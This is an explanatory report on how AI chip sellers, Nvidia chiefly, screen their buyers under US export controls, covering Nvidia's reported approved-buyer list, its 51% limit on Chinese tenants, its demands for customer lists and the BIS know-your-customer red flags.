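# Customer screening by AI chip vendors: whether it could become an industry standard and what it would ask of buyers worldwide

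## What customer screening of AI chip buyers is

Customer screening is the checks a seller of AI chips makes on who a buyer is, who owns it, what it will do with the chips and whom it will serve. An AI chip here is a processor built for training or running AI models and powerful enough to fall under US export controls. (Since late 2026, US rules have used "SI", for super intelligence, in place of "AI".) The seller may be the company that designed the chip, such as the US firm Nvidia, or a server maker or distributor further along the supply chain. Sellers screen to avoid supplying anyone whom US law bars from having the chip, or anyone likely to pass it on to such a person.

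### Why the United States restricts AI chips

Training an advanced AI model takes at least thousands of these chips, and the US government wants to keep that much computing power away from China's armed forces and security services. When it introduced its first broad export controls in October 2022, it named military modernisation, weapons development and surveillance among its concerns.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which can still apply to a chip when it is resold abroad. A distributor in Singapore may therefore need a US licence to resell a server containing one to a third country, even if neither the distributor nor the buyer is American.

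Whether a sale needs a licence depends partly on the chip. BIS relies heavily on a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A chip that can perform 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second has a TPP of 8,000.

It also depends on the buyer, and the rules about buyers have grown more demanding. Nvidia's *Form 10-K* (2025), its annual report to US regulators, describes the changes. In August 2022 the government announced licence requirements for exports of two leading Nvidia chips, the A100 and H100, to China and Russia. In October 2023 it extended the requirements to more chips and to three lists of countries, which included Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. One of those lists, Country Group D:5, consists of the countries under a US arms embargo, including China,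 and the chip rules add Macau. The October 2023 rule also covered exports to other countries if the buyer, or its ultimate parent (the company at the top of its chain of ownership), had its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau.

That provision is the main reason vendors have to ask about ownership when they screen customers. Under it, a data centre company in Japan that belongs to a Beijing group needs a licence for a chip that a Japanese-owned competitor can buy without one, and a vendor can't tell the two apart by delivery address.

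A licence requirement is also narrower than a ban on trade with China. Nvidia designed less powerful chips for Chinese buyers and sold them legally for long periods. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that one of these chips, the H20, made up about 13% of Nvidia's AI computing sales between February 2024 and April 2025, when the US government stopped its export. A seller therefore has to check whether it may sell a particular chip to a particular buyer, and cannot rely on a list of forbidden countries.

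### From designer to tenant

Nvidia is the best example of how a chip reaches its user because it discloses more about its sales than its rivals do. It owns no chip factories, so it sends its designs to foundries, which manufacture chips for other companies. It names Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and Samsung as its foundries. It buys memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. Contractors such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet then assemble, test and package the product. The foundries deal with Nvidia and have no contract with the chip's eventual user.

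Nvidia usually sells its chips first to what it calls direct customers, which include server makers, distributors, circuit board makers and system integrators (firms that build complete installations for others). Three direct customers accounted for about a third of its revenue (12%, 11% and 11%) in fiscal 2025, which ended in January 2025. Nvidia has a contract with each of them and invoices each one.

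Cloud providers, internet companies, other businesses and public bodies are mostly indirect customers, one step further from Nvidia. Nvidia estimates how much they buy from purchase orders, product specifications and its own sales data, and warns that the true figures may differ. One indirect customer accounted for an estimated 10% or more of that year's $130.5 billion revenue, or at least $13 billion. Nvidia does have some knowledge of who these firms are, because its engineers help cloud providers and other end users plan their systems before a sale. But that knowledge comes from working relationships, and it is likely to be much better for a giant cloud company than for a small one that buys through a distributor.

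The server maker is next in the supply chain. It seldom ships loose chips. An older type of server holds eight chips, and the most common format for Nvidia's Blackwell generation is a rack of 72 that sells for roughly $3 million. According to Epoch AI, most buyers do not get their servers fully assembled from Nvidia; firms such as Dell and Supermicro build or sell them. Those firms know who placed the order and where the shipment went, but if the order came from a distributor, they may know little about the distributor's customer.

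The last company in the physical supply chain is the one that installs the servers. It is often a cloud provider, which rents out the computing power to tenants. Some providers, such as Amazon and Microsoft, are very large general businesses. Others are neoclouds, whose main business is buying AI chips and renting out their computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most developers of the most advanced AI models do not own the chips they use, so the tenant matters as much as the owner. Only the cloud provider deals with the tenant directly. It can see the tenant's account, payment and use of computing power, but the tenant may have customers of its own whom the provider never deals with.

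So each firm tends to know its immediate supplier and its immediate buyer. A seller that screens its buyers tries to learn about people further down the chain by making the sale depend on what the buyer discloses about them. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) describes a recent case, first reported by CNBC, in which sellers of Nvidia chips told neoclouds that they would supply nothing if any of the capacity went to Chinese firms. The sellers imposed this condition on the neoclouds to control who the neoclouds' customers could be.

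### Where a chip is billed and where it goes

Company accounts are a poor guide to where chips are. In the best-known example, Nvidia booked $23.7 billion of its fiscal 2025 revenue, or 18%, to customers with a billing address in Singapore, but shipments there came to less than 2% (Caro 2026, *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, citing Nvidia's filings). Nvidia said customers used Singapore to centralise invoicing and that the goods almost always went elsewhere.

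Singapore's government gave a similar account. In February 2025 Tan See Leng, the Second Minister for Trade and Industry, said that products physically delivered to the country made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue, according to TrendForce's *Singapore States Less Than 1% of NVIDIA’s Revenue Tied to Physical Shipments* (2025). Tan added that global companies commonly bill through a regional hub. That is true, and the gap between billing and deliveries is not by itself evidence of wrongdoing. But an American cloud company that pays from a Singapore office for servers in Japan would produce the same pattern as a smuggler, so the two can't be distinguished from the revenue table.

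Nvidia has since changed its method. In the *Segment Information* note to its fiscal 2026 accounts, it assigns revenue to the country where the customer has its headquarters, and cautions that the end customer and shipping location may differ. This is closer to the legal test, in which headquarters also matter. But the figures still reflect the firm that paid Nvidia, so when a server maker headquartered in Taiwan buys the chips, the revenue counts as Taiwanese no matter who ends up with the server.

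Screening is meant to prevent diversion, which is the movement of a chip, after a sale that looked lawful, to a person, place or use the law forbids. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of diversion and pointed out that one of the company's Grace Blackwell systems weighs nearly two tonnes. This was not a strong argument, because a buyer with a warehouse and a freight company can easily move two tonnes. On 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that computers containing Nvidia chips are smuggled, and spoke of "sources of leakages" along a vast and complicated supply chain. Caro compares the two statements and argues that Nvidia's business never depended on knowing where its chips ended up. The accounts fit that reading, at least for sales through intermediaries.

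### Two senses of "chip-level"

People sometimes call customer screening by vendors a "chip-level" control. The term is ambiguous, but here it means checks made at the point of sale. The seller relies on documents such as company registers, ownership charts, contracts, delivery addresses and written statements about use, and does most of this work before the chips ship.

"Chip-level" can also refer to technical checks built into the chip or the software that runs it. The leading example is location verification, which estimates where a chip is after delivery. This can support screening. If a buyer promised to install its servers in one country and the chips turn up in another, the seller has a reason to investigate and to hold back the next order. But it does not replace screening, because a chip's location doesn't show who owns the building or who has logged in from abroad.

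A cloud provider's screening of its tenants is different again, because the provider is checking people who want to use chips that will stay where they are. A Chinese company can rent computing power in a Malaysian data centre without any server crossing a border, so a vendor could not detect the rental even from a perfect record of deliveries. Vendor screening and tenant screening overlap when a vendor makes its sales depend on whom the cloud provider serves, and much of the recent dispute is about such demands.

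### Who sells AI chips

The reach of one company's screening depends on how much of the market it supplies. Nvidia is well ahead, although estimates of its lead vary with what is counted. The newest, from November, is in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026), which says Nvidia supplies about 60% of AI computing power. In May, Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) put its share of the AI chip market at about 70%. The two figures may rest on different measures, so they are weak evidence that Nvidia's share fell between May and November.

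Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives a more detailed breakdown for the last quarter of 2025. It converts each vendor's shipments into the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak performance. The percentages below, except Nvidia's, are calculated from Voronoi's shipment figures, and the last column draws on Epoch AI's research.

| Vendor | Shipments, in H100 equivalents | Share | How the chips mainly reach users |
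|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% | Sale, largely through server makers and distributors |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% | Google's own use and rental through its cloud; sales to outside firms are starting |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% | Sale, with Meta and Microsoft as the main buyers in 2024 |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% | Amazon's own use and rental through its cloud |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% | Sale, chiefly to Chinese customers |

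Google and Amazon together shipped more than a quarter of the computing power in the table, but most of it had no outside buyer to screen. The companies keep those chips and rent out access to them, so the only check available is screening the tenants. This part of the market is growing. Tom's Hardware cites a forecast that custom chips, which cloud companies design for their own needs, will go into 27.8% of the AI servers shipped in 2026.

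The distinction between renting and selling chips is also becoming less clear. Google designs its chips, known as TPUs, while the US chip company Broadcom handles their physical design and orders them from TSMC. Epoch AI notes that Broadcom planned to sell TPUs to outside customers such as the AI developer Anthropic. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that by late October 2026, OpenAI was planning to buy TPUs as well, and Oracle had become the first major cloud company besides Google to offer them for rent. Each such deal creates a buyer that could be screened, but it is not obvious whether Google or Broadcom would be responsible for the screening.

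Chinese vendors are a separate case because Huawei, Cambricon and the chip units of Alibaba and Baidu sell mainly in China, where a US rule on what sellers must ask their buyers has little practical effect. According to figures from the research firm IDC, reported in The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*, Chinese companies supplied nearly 41% of the roughly 4 million AI cards shipped in China in 2025. Huawei alone shipped about 812,000. Nvidia still had 55% of the market. These figures count cards without adjusting for how powerful each one is, so they can't be compared directly with the table.

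Ownership of the chips is concentrated too, though less so than their supply. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, up from 63% in early 2024. Chip sellers can identify these companies without an investigation. Screening is harder for smaller and newer buyers, who account for a substantial share of sales. Tunguz (2026), in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, splits Nvidia's latest quarterly data-centre sales into $60.1 billion from the largest cloud companies and $47.5 billion from neoclouds and leading AI developers. Strict screening of neoclouds puts some of that $47.5 billion at risk, which gives Nvidia a commercial reason to be cautious about how far it goes.

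### Three levels of spread

Screening could spread through the industry to different degrees, and it helps to keep three levels apart.

The legal floor is the set of duties the law puts on all sellers. US law already requires a seller to ask further questions when it sees a red flag, or warning sign, in a transaction. BIS has also had a rule on remote access to advanced chips since 19 November 2026. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reports that Nvidia told its customers the rule could expose them to lawsuits for serving Chinese clients.

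Vendor policy is whatever a seller chooses to require beyond what the law requires. One example is Nvidia's list of approved buyers, which *Nvidia builds a white list* (Constantin, 2026) described in July. Another is the 51% rule, a reported demand that cloud customers sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) covers the reaction to it. Vendor policy can be hard to distinguish from legal duty in practice. The sellers in Stan's report went well past 51% by refusing all Chinese tenants just after the new rule came out, and an outsider cannot easily tell how much of that was legally required and how much was due to nervousness.

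A common standard would be one set of checks that all vendors use and recognise. A university that had passed Nvidia's checks could then buy from AMD without starting again.

Without a licence, no seller under US rules can lawfully supply a buyer that fails the legal minimum, but a buyer that fails only one vendor's own policy can still try another vendor. A common standard might remove that option, because every vendor would apply the same test and perhaps rely on the same screening result.

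## How Nvidia checks its buyers

Nvidia used to present buying its chips as simple. In July 2025 Huang said that customers such as Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman could "just call me", according to Benzinga's *As Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg And Sam Altman Chase Nvidia AI Chips*. Some of the checking fell to server makers. In December 2024 The Information reported that Nvidia had asked Dell and Supermicro to audit their customers in Southeast Asia and confirm that those customers still had the servers they had bought. Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025) noted that the report cited one person.

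During 2026 Nvidia reportedly began to do more of the checking itself, before the sale. Four measures were reported between July and November: a list of approved buyers in Asia, a limit on how much cloud providers may sell to Chinese companies, some sellers' refusal to supply cloud providers that have any Chinese tenants, and a demand for cloud providers' customer lists. Nvidia has not published the terms of any of them. The Financial Times (FT), CNBC and The Information first reported the measures, mostly citing unnamed sources, and other outlets' summaries sometimes disagree about the details.

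### The approved-buyer list

On 13 July 2026 the FT, citing three people familiar with the matter, reported that Nvidia had drawn up a "white list" of Asian companies allowed to buy its AI chips, and that more than half of its earlier customers in the region had failed to get onto it. Reuters could not immediately verify the story or get a response from Nvidia, according to its report carried by The Standard (*Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown FT reports*). *Nvidia cuts list of approved Asian chip buyers by more than half* (Wang, 2026) describes the list as internal to Nvidia, so a company presumably can't look up its own status or a competitor's.

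The "more than half" figure counts customers, so it is a poor guide to the number of chips involved. Neoclouds failed particularly often. If most of them were small, Nvidia may have lost much less than half of its Asian sales. The closer checks took place in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan, which Constantin says came up most often in diversion cases over the previous two years. It is unclear whether Nvidia examined its customers elsewhere in Asia as thoroughly.

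According to the FT's sources, Nvidia's staff verify a buyer's contracts, visit its data centres and interview end users. Fusion Worldwide's *Nvidia just cut half its Asia AI chip buyers* describes this work in the most detail, but it is a weaker source, an electronics distributor's blog post based partly on other press reports. According to the post, the field teams confirm that a claimed data centre exists and has real computing capacity, and they look for a contract that reflects a genuine relationship with an identifiable end user. They then interview the people who run the site and compare their answers with the paperwork.

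The accounts differ on whom Nvidia interviews. Fusion Worldwide mentions the site's own staff, The Standard mentions end users, and *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* (Morales, 2026) describes calls to customers to check that their business is genuine. The difference affects how reliable the interviews are, because a site manager works for the buyer and has a reason to back up its story. An end user that rents computing capacity from the buyer is at least a separate company, although a dishonest buyer could supply a cooperative one.

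These checks work well against shell companies, which exist mainly on paper and have no data centre to show a visitor. They are less useful against a working neocloud that rents its chips to Chinese firms. In July US law still largely allowed such rentals, and an inspector would have found an operating data centre with real tenants. An inspector can also confirm only what is there on the day of the visit.

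Nvidia decides who goes on the list. The FT's sources said, without giving specifics, that the Commerce Department provided oversight and political backing. The department did not immediately respond to Reuters. The reporting does not suggest that officials approve individual companies. A place on the list is therefore not an export licence, and a buyer whose ultimate parent is in Beijing would still need one even if Nvidia had cleared it by mistake.

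A company that fails the review loses its authorisation to buy, but it can apply again after making changes. Fusion Worldwide says the company must then provide further ownership documents and proof of active data-centre capacity, and cites the news site Tech Times for the view that the standard is high. Asking for ownership documents makes sense given the US rules on parent companies. Proving active capacity is harder for newcomers, because a neocloud that needs the chips to open its first data centre has none to show unless Nvidia accepts a finished building or older equipment. Nvidia has published no criteria, deadline or appeal procedure that would settle this.

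The pressure for all this came from Washington. In May 2026 the Commerce Department issued guidance meant to keep advanced chips from the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies. On 1 June Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Nvidia's general counsel and the chair of its board's audit committee. In March prosecutors had charged three people linked to Supermicro with conspiring to divert servers to China. Warren asked whether the audit committee had since evaluated Nvidia's customer checks and its monitoring of products after sale, and whether anyone independent, such as an external auditor, had examined its compliance programme. She requested answers by 18 June.

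Warren's letter probably did not start the review, because the FT described checks that had been building up over several months. But her question about independent auditors still applies, because Nvidia's own staff carry out these checks and Nvidia earns money when a buyer passes.

### The 51% rule

The white list governs who may buy, while the 51% rule also covers a cloud provider's business after it has bought. The FT reported the rule on 3 November, citing five people familiar with the matter, more sources than there are for any other measure here. The requirement to sell at least 51% of services to non-Chinese companies applies to new contracts, not existing ones, according to *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). ServerNews' *NVIDIA ограничила сотрудничество облачных провайдеров с Китаем* (2026), a Russian summary of the same FT article,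 adds that the rule covers all Nvidia's customers, not only data centres in Asia.

Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the rule when the news agency AFP asked about it. In a statement, it argued that American AI infrastructure had to win worldwide and that US policy encouraged cloud providers to build on American technology. Nvidia was defending sales to foreign clouds in general, and didn't address a limit on their tenants. By the end of the month Stan, summarising CNBC, was reporting that Nvidia "had said" it would apply the limit. Nvidia may have confirmed this publicly, but the phrase could equally refer to what it had told its customers.

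Nvidia reportedly passed the rule on by word of mouth, through its sales force and regional teams. Providers therefore have no text to consult, and salespeople in different countries may explain the rule differently. It is also unclear what the percentage measures. According to Stan, the FT's word is "services". Udinmwen treats the rule as a revenue threshold. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* refers to 51% "non-Chinese outfits", which sounds like a count of client firms. Stan's later article gives the limit as half of a customer's GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of AI chip Nvidia sells).

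These readings can give opposite results. Suppose a provider has 1,000 chips and ten tenants, one of them Chinese. The Chinese tenant reserves 600 chips at $4 an hour each and runs them half the time. The other nine together reserve the remaining 400 chips at $7 an hour per chip and run them constantly.

| What the 51% counts | Chinese share | Non-Chinese share | Does the provider comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
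| Tenants | 10% | 90% | Yes |
| Revenue | 46% | 54% | Yes |
| Hours of actual use | 43% | 57% | Yes |
| Chips reserved | 60% | 40% | No |

If the aim is to limit the computing power available to Chinese companies, the closest measure would be a count of chips adjusted for their performance. Revenue is easier to check because providers already keep accounts, but it is easier to manipulate. A provider could charge its Chinese tenants less, or sell more of an unrelated service to everyone else.

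It is also unclear whether the percentage is calculated from the new chips alone or from the provider's whole business. A provider with many Chinese tenants under old agreements might buy new chips and rent all of them to European firms. It would easily comply if only the new chips count, but it could still fall short if the whole business counts, and the exemption for existing agreements would then help it little.

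Any limit expressed as a share also treats large and small providers very differently. ServerNews mentions that the Chinese company Tencent agreed to rent 100,000 advanced chips from Oracle, and that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, secured access to 36,000 through Aolani Cloud in Southeast Asia. A deal on that scale might be a modest part of Oracle's business and nearly the whole of a small neocloud's. The 51% rule would then stop the neocloud and leave Oracle free to add more Chinese tenants as it grew. For this reason it puts no ceiling on the total that Chinese firms can rent. (The US rule that followed in November uses a fixed amount of computing power.)

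#### What makes a customer Chinese

Nvidia may apply the 51% rule using the headquarters test in the US chip rules, which also covers where a company's ultimate parent is headquartered, but nobody has reported that it does.

Nvidia's treatment of one earlier customer suggests a different, or at least narrower, approach. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, leased Nvidia capacity to the Chinese technology group Alibaba at many of its sites in Southeast Asia. When asked whether Megaspeed was diverting chips, an Nvidia spokesperson said there was no evidence of it. According to Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, a weak source because it is a repost, the spokesperson added that Megaspeed was fully owned and operated outside China, had no Chinese shareholders, and provided permitted services. Nvidia's answer dealt mainly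 with who owned the buyer, whereas the 51% rule depends on who the tenants are. A company could pass the ownership test while almost all of its tenants were Chinese.

Some tenants would be hard to classify under either approach. ByteDance's subsidiary in Singapore would count as Chinese under a headquarters test that looks at the parent, but not under one that looks only at the company that signed the contract. An AI startup that moved from Beijing to Singapore might have no Chinese parent but still employ most of its staff in China. A Japanese reseller might rent a thousand chips and sublet them all to Chinese developers. If the cloud provider counts only its direct tenants, the reseller's contract would help the provider reach 51%.

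#### Who checks the figures

Accounts of the 51% rule include no auditor, form, reporting period or penalty beyond the loss of new supply. Most likely, the provider reports its own figures and Nvidia's regional staff decide whether to believe them. Nvidia could inspect contracts, as it does for the white list, but contracts only show what tenants have agreed to pay for. Nvidia would need the provider's billing or usage records to find out how much each tenant used.

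Customers seem to have doubted how firmly Nvidia would apply the rule. According to ServerNews, a Singapore company told the FT that strict enforcement would certainly hurt business because customers without links to China were hard to find.

### Sellers that refuse any Chinese tenants

BIS issued its rule on remote access on 16 November (CBS News, *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*, 2026), less than two weeks after the 51% rule became public. By the next day, Nvidia had sent customers the warning about lawsuits that Morales covered. The BIS rule took effect two days later. On 26 November CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that sellers were refusing any neocloud that would rent to Chinese firms. Neither Nvidia nor the Commerce Department immediately responded to CNBC.

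Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, told CNBC that the Commerce Department had issued rules "to close off indirect access", and pointed to smuggling and to remote use of data centres in other countries. His remarks confirm the purpose of the US rule, but they are not evidence that the government asked sellers to refuse every Chinese tenant.

The order of events suggests that the sellers refused all Chinese rentals to avoid a difficult calculation. Nvidia's notice warned customers about a legal risk and, as far as the reporting shows, did not forbid Chinese business. But the new rule requires a licence only above a certain amount of computing power, so a seller that wanted to allow lawful Chinese rentals would have to estimate how much each neocloud was providing and to whom. Under a full refusal, the neocloud loses tenants it could lawfully serve, and the seller may lose the neocloud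 as a customer. Nvidia may still have encouraged the stricter condition in private, since the evidence comes from two unnamed people and no document.

The sellers in CNBC's report are also unnamed. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) calls them distributors. Their terms matter a great deal because most buyers get their servers from a company other than Nvidia. A neocloud might satisfy Nvidia that 60% of its business is non-Chinese and still be refused by its usual distributor. It could then try another, which may well be less strict if each seller decides for itself whom to refuse.

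A ban on all Chinese tenants removes the arguments about revenue, chips and hours, but it makes the definition of a Chinese company more important, because one misclassified tenant is enough to break the condition. The neocloud also has to promise whom it will rent to before it has the chips, and by the time a Chinese tenant appears, the servers are installed and paid for. The reports don't mention any right to recover them. The seller's obvious remedy is to withhold the next order, a threat that is serious only if the neocloud is still expanding.

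In the same weeks, Nvidia told the firms that build its AI servers to halt deliveries to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand until it had decided how to meet the new controls, according to an FT report cited by Faisal. The pause applied to whole countries, so a customer's own record was largely irrelevant. Unless Nvidia made exceptions, even a Singapore company that had passed the July review and had no Chinese tenants would have had to wait.

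### Customer lists before chips

At the end of November, The Information reported that Nvidia had begun asking neoclouds for the names of their customers. According to Faisal's summary, dated 30 November, a neocloud must list its customers and the capacity each one needs before Nvidia allocates it any chips. Nvidia can also take chips back if the data centre they were meant for falls behind schedule. Nvidia declined to comment. Faisal doesn't say how many people The Information spoke to. The original report appears to be The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia*, a newsletter about how Nvidia divides its output among cloud customers.

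The tenant list may be the most useful of the four measures for screening. With tenants' names, Nvidia can look up each company, check its parent and ask why a small firm needs 5,000 chips, which it could not do if the provider only promised to keep its Chinese business below half. Nvidia could also use the list to verify the 51% rule, at least on the day of the order. But a neocloud often orders chips before it has signed up all its tenants, so the list may be out of date when the data centre opens. It is unclear from Faisal's account whether Nvidia wants signed contracts, expected customers or both. It is also unclear whether the neocloud has to name its tenants' own customers.

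The right to take chips back is also ambiguous. It could let Nvidia reassign chips it has set aside but not yet delivered, which would be an ordinary supply contract term. It could also let Nvidia recover chips the neocloud has already received and paid for, which would be much more unusual and would need clear wording about ownership and refunds. Faisal's phrase, chips "meant for" a late data centre, fits the first reading slightly better.

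### Export compliance and Nvidia's own interests

Faisal presents the customer lists as a response to export controls. The controls partly explain why Nvidia asks for them, but a company with no export obligations might ask for the same information. Nvidia wants its chips to go to neoclouds that can pay for them and use them. The names of a neocloud's customers and the amounts they need show whether there is real demand behind its order.

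The right to reclaim chips from a late project looks even more like a commercial term, since construction delays are not an export offence. It could help somewhat with compliance, because servers stored in a warehouse until a building is finished are easier to divert than servers in use, but Nvidia would have reason to want it anyway.

Nvidia also has a large financial stake in these customers. Faisal reports that Nvidia has disclosed potential purchasing commitments to neoclouds of up to $32 billion, which take effect only if the operator secures financing, installs the equipment and wins Nvidia's approval. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* uses a wider count that puts the total at stake above $170 billion, and compares Nvidia to a central bank that props up its customers and their demand. Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress,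 told investors on 17 November that the company would be "disciplined and selective" in its support. With this much at stake, Nvidia would want to see its customers' order books whatever the law required.

Nvidia would also gain information that its customers might prefer to keep private. It financially backs some neoclouds and supplies their competitors. Competitors that hand over their customer lists have to trust Nvidia not to use them to help the firms it backs. There is no report of Nvidia doing so, but the published accounts don't describe any safeguard against it.

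The chips may no longer be scarce. Faisal writes that demand still exceeds supply, so Nvidia's allocations decide which neoclouds grow. But The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus in recent weeks. Thousands of Nvidia's B300 chips, many intended for data centres serving Chinese firms, have come up for resale since the US rule, and the price of renting one has fallen by about 7% in a month, to $7.19 an hour. Customer lists would help Nvidia choose among buyers in a shortage and spot orders that nobody needs in a glut.

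Nvidia sometimes has a commercial reason to avoid stricter checks. According to Faisal, the investment bank Jefferies estimates that the US rule could cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, so the company has good reason to preserve lawful Chinese demand. The 51% rule did this by allowing a provider to sell up to 49% of its services to Chinese companies, while giving Nvidia a limit to show Washington.

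#### Who makes the decision

Since 17 November, Nvidia's existing global trade compliance team has reported to a new board committee on export controls, according to Bonifacic (2026), in *NVIDIA Establishes Export Control Committee Following Jensen Huang Resignation*. Inquisitr's *Nvidia creates 3-member export control panel as Jensen Huang exits* (2026) adds that Suzanne Nora Johnson leads the three-member panel and that the security team also reports to it. Huang had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his relationship with a former head of Megaspeed, which is now suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. He returned as chief executive later in November.

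The new arrangement lets compliance staff reach the board without going through the sales organisation or the chief executive, which should make it easier for them to turn down a large order. But neither article describes the committee as ruling on individual buyers, and it is more likely to set policy and review difficult cases.

Nvidia decides separately how to allocate its chips, and The Information describes Huang as having always watched closely how they are divided among cloud customers. In response to speculation that chips went to the highest bidder, Nvidia said its policy was "first-come, first-served", according to AI-Radar's *Nvidia's AI GPU Allocation Policy*, which summarises a report by the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES. If Nvidia now considers a neocloud's customers and construction schedule before allocating chips, it can no longer be going only by the order in which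 requests arrive.

A neocloud can therefore pass the export checks and still receive no chips. Unless Nvidia explains its reasons, the company may not know which decision went against it or what to fix. If the problem is its ownership or its Chinese tenants, it might have to change its shareholder structure or end a contract. If Nvidia doubts that the data centre will open on time, the neocloud needs financing and a builder.

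## What US export law already asks of every chip seller

Nvidia's approved list and customer limits are its own policy, but every seller of AI chips, from Nvidia and AMD to a small distributor in Singapore, already had legal duties before the remote-access rule of November 2026. Some of these duties depend on what the seller knows. Others apply even if the seller makes an honest mistake, and lawyers now include checking a buyer's ultimate parent among them.

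### What counts as knowledge

Several prohibitions in the EAR apply only if the seller has "knowledge" of the fact that makes the sale unlawful, such as a military end use. NYU's compliance and enforcement blog quotes the definition, which covers both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. Under BIS's currently published text, officials can infer this awareness from evidence that a person consciously disregarded known facts or wilfully avoided learning the facts. A salesperson who ships servers after reading in an email that they will go on to Shenzhen has knowledge, and one who asks the customer not to mention where the servers are going very probably does too.

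The definition of "knowledge" concerns what a particular seller was aware of. In 2004 BIS proposed adding a "reasonable person" standard, which would have shifted the focus to what a sensible seller in the same position would have realised. The current definition keeps the older wording, so carelessness alone probably does not count as knowledge.

### Ask, then clear, apply or decline

The practical instructions are in BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, an appendix to the EAR that contains its "know your customer" guidance. They follow a sequence:

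1. The seller looks for red flags in the information that reaches it in the normal course of business.
2. If there are none, it may go ahead and rely on what the customer has told it.
3. If there is a red flag, it must ask about the end use, the end user and the final destination.
4. It then looks at everything again. If the answers explain the red flag, it may ship.
5. If they don't, it must either decline the sale or give BIS the full facts, normally in a licence application, and wait. A seller that ships anyway risks a finding that it had knowledge of a violation.

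If there are no red flags, a seller has no general duty to verify the customer's statements or, in BIS's phrase, to "go behind" them. But BIS warns firms not to "self-blind" to red flags, for example by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing the end use, and usually treats such a policy as an aggravating factor. BIS can also attribute an employee's knowledge to the whole firm. If a vendor's engineer learns that a cluster is for a forbidden user, the vendor may be liable even if the engineer never told the compliance team.

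BIS lists 29 red flags in the appendix. Many would fit any expensive product: the customer has little business background, offers cash where buyers normally use financing, turns down routine installation, or gives a freight forwarder as the final destination. One that is particularly relevant to AI chips applies when the seller can't tell who will ultimately own or use the goods. BIS's example is an order from a distributor that would never use the equipment itself. BIS says sellers of certain products, including advanced computing products, would normally have this information. Distributors often buy AI servers, so a server maker that ships to one without learning whom the order is for has a red flag to resolve.

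Another red flag concerns foreign buyers partly owned by an organisation on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive US goods. A seller that knows of such ownership must find out how large the share is. BIS added this red flag in September 2025 and suspended it for a year that November.

### The May 2025 guidance on AI chips

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) adds 11 further red flags that are more specific. Some concern the site, such as a data centre that can't confirm it has the power, cooling and space to run the servers, or a home address given for more chips than an individual could use. Others concern the identity of the customer or its users, such as a customer that refuses to say where its ultimate parent is headquartered, or a cloud provider that can't affirm that none of its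 users are headquartered in China.

One of the new red flags applies to any customer that received no advanced AI chips before October 2022, and another applies to any customer that did but has received significantly more since. Demand for AI chips has grown enormously since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so nearly every serious buyer fits one of these descriptions. A seller that took the guidance literally would have to question almost all of its customers. It could rarely rely on a customer's word, because that is allowed only when there are no red flags.

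BIS also recommends seven due-diligence actions for new customers and cloud providers, especially those outside a group of mostly allied countries. The seller should check when the company was founded, who owns it and whether the order fits its business. It should obtain a signed end-user certificate and a written statement from the data centre that it can run the servers. Sites above 10 megawatts deserve extra scrutiny. BIS calls it best practice to visit the data centre or send an independent auditor.

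Nvidia's site visits in 2026 closely resemble this advice. Its 51% rule does not. BIS suggested that a cloud provider should confirm it gives nobody access to the chips to train AI models for companies from D:5 countries or Macau, while the 51% rule only limits business with Chinese companies. Both approaches were open to a vendor, because renting computing power to a Chinese company was not in itself unlawful. A licence requirement could arise if the seller or provider knew that the resulting model would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. (The November 2026 rule added a threshold of 12 million TPP.)

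Most of the May 2025 document is advice, and BIS says its suggested questions for buyers need not replace a seller's existing forms. Ignoring the advice still carries a legal risk. Mondaq's *US export controls on AI diffusion officially paused* says that such guidance gives exporters "knowledge", which can create a licence requirement. A seller that has read that an unknown parent company is a warning sign would struggle to argue later that it saw nothing unusual.

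### The headquarters of the ultimate parent

The licence requirement based on where a buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered took effect on 17 November 2023. At first, sellers needed a licence under this rule only if they knew the chips were for a covered company.

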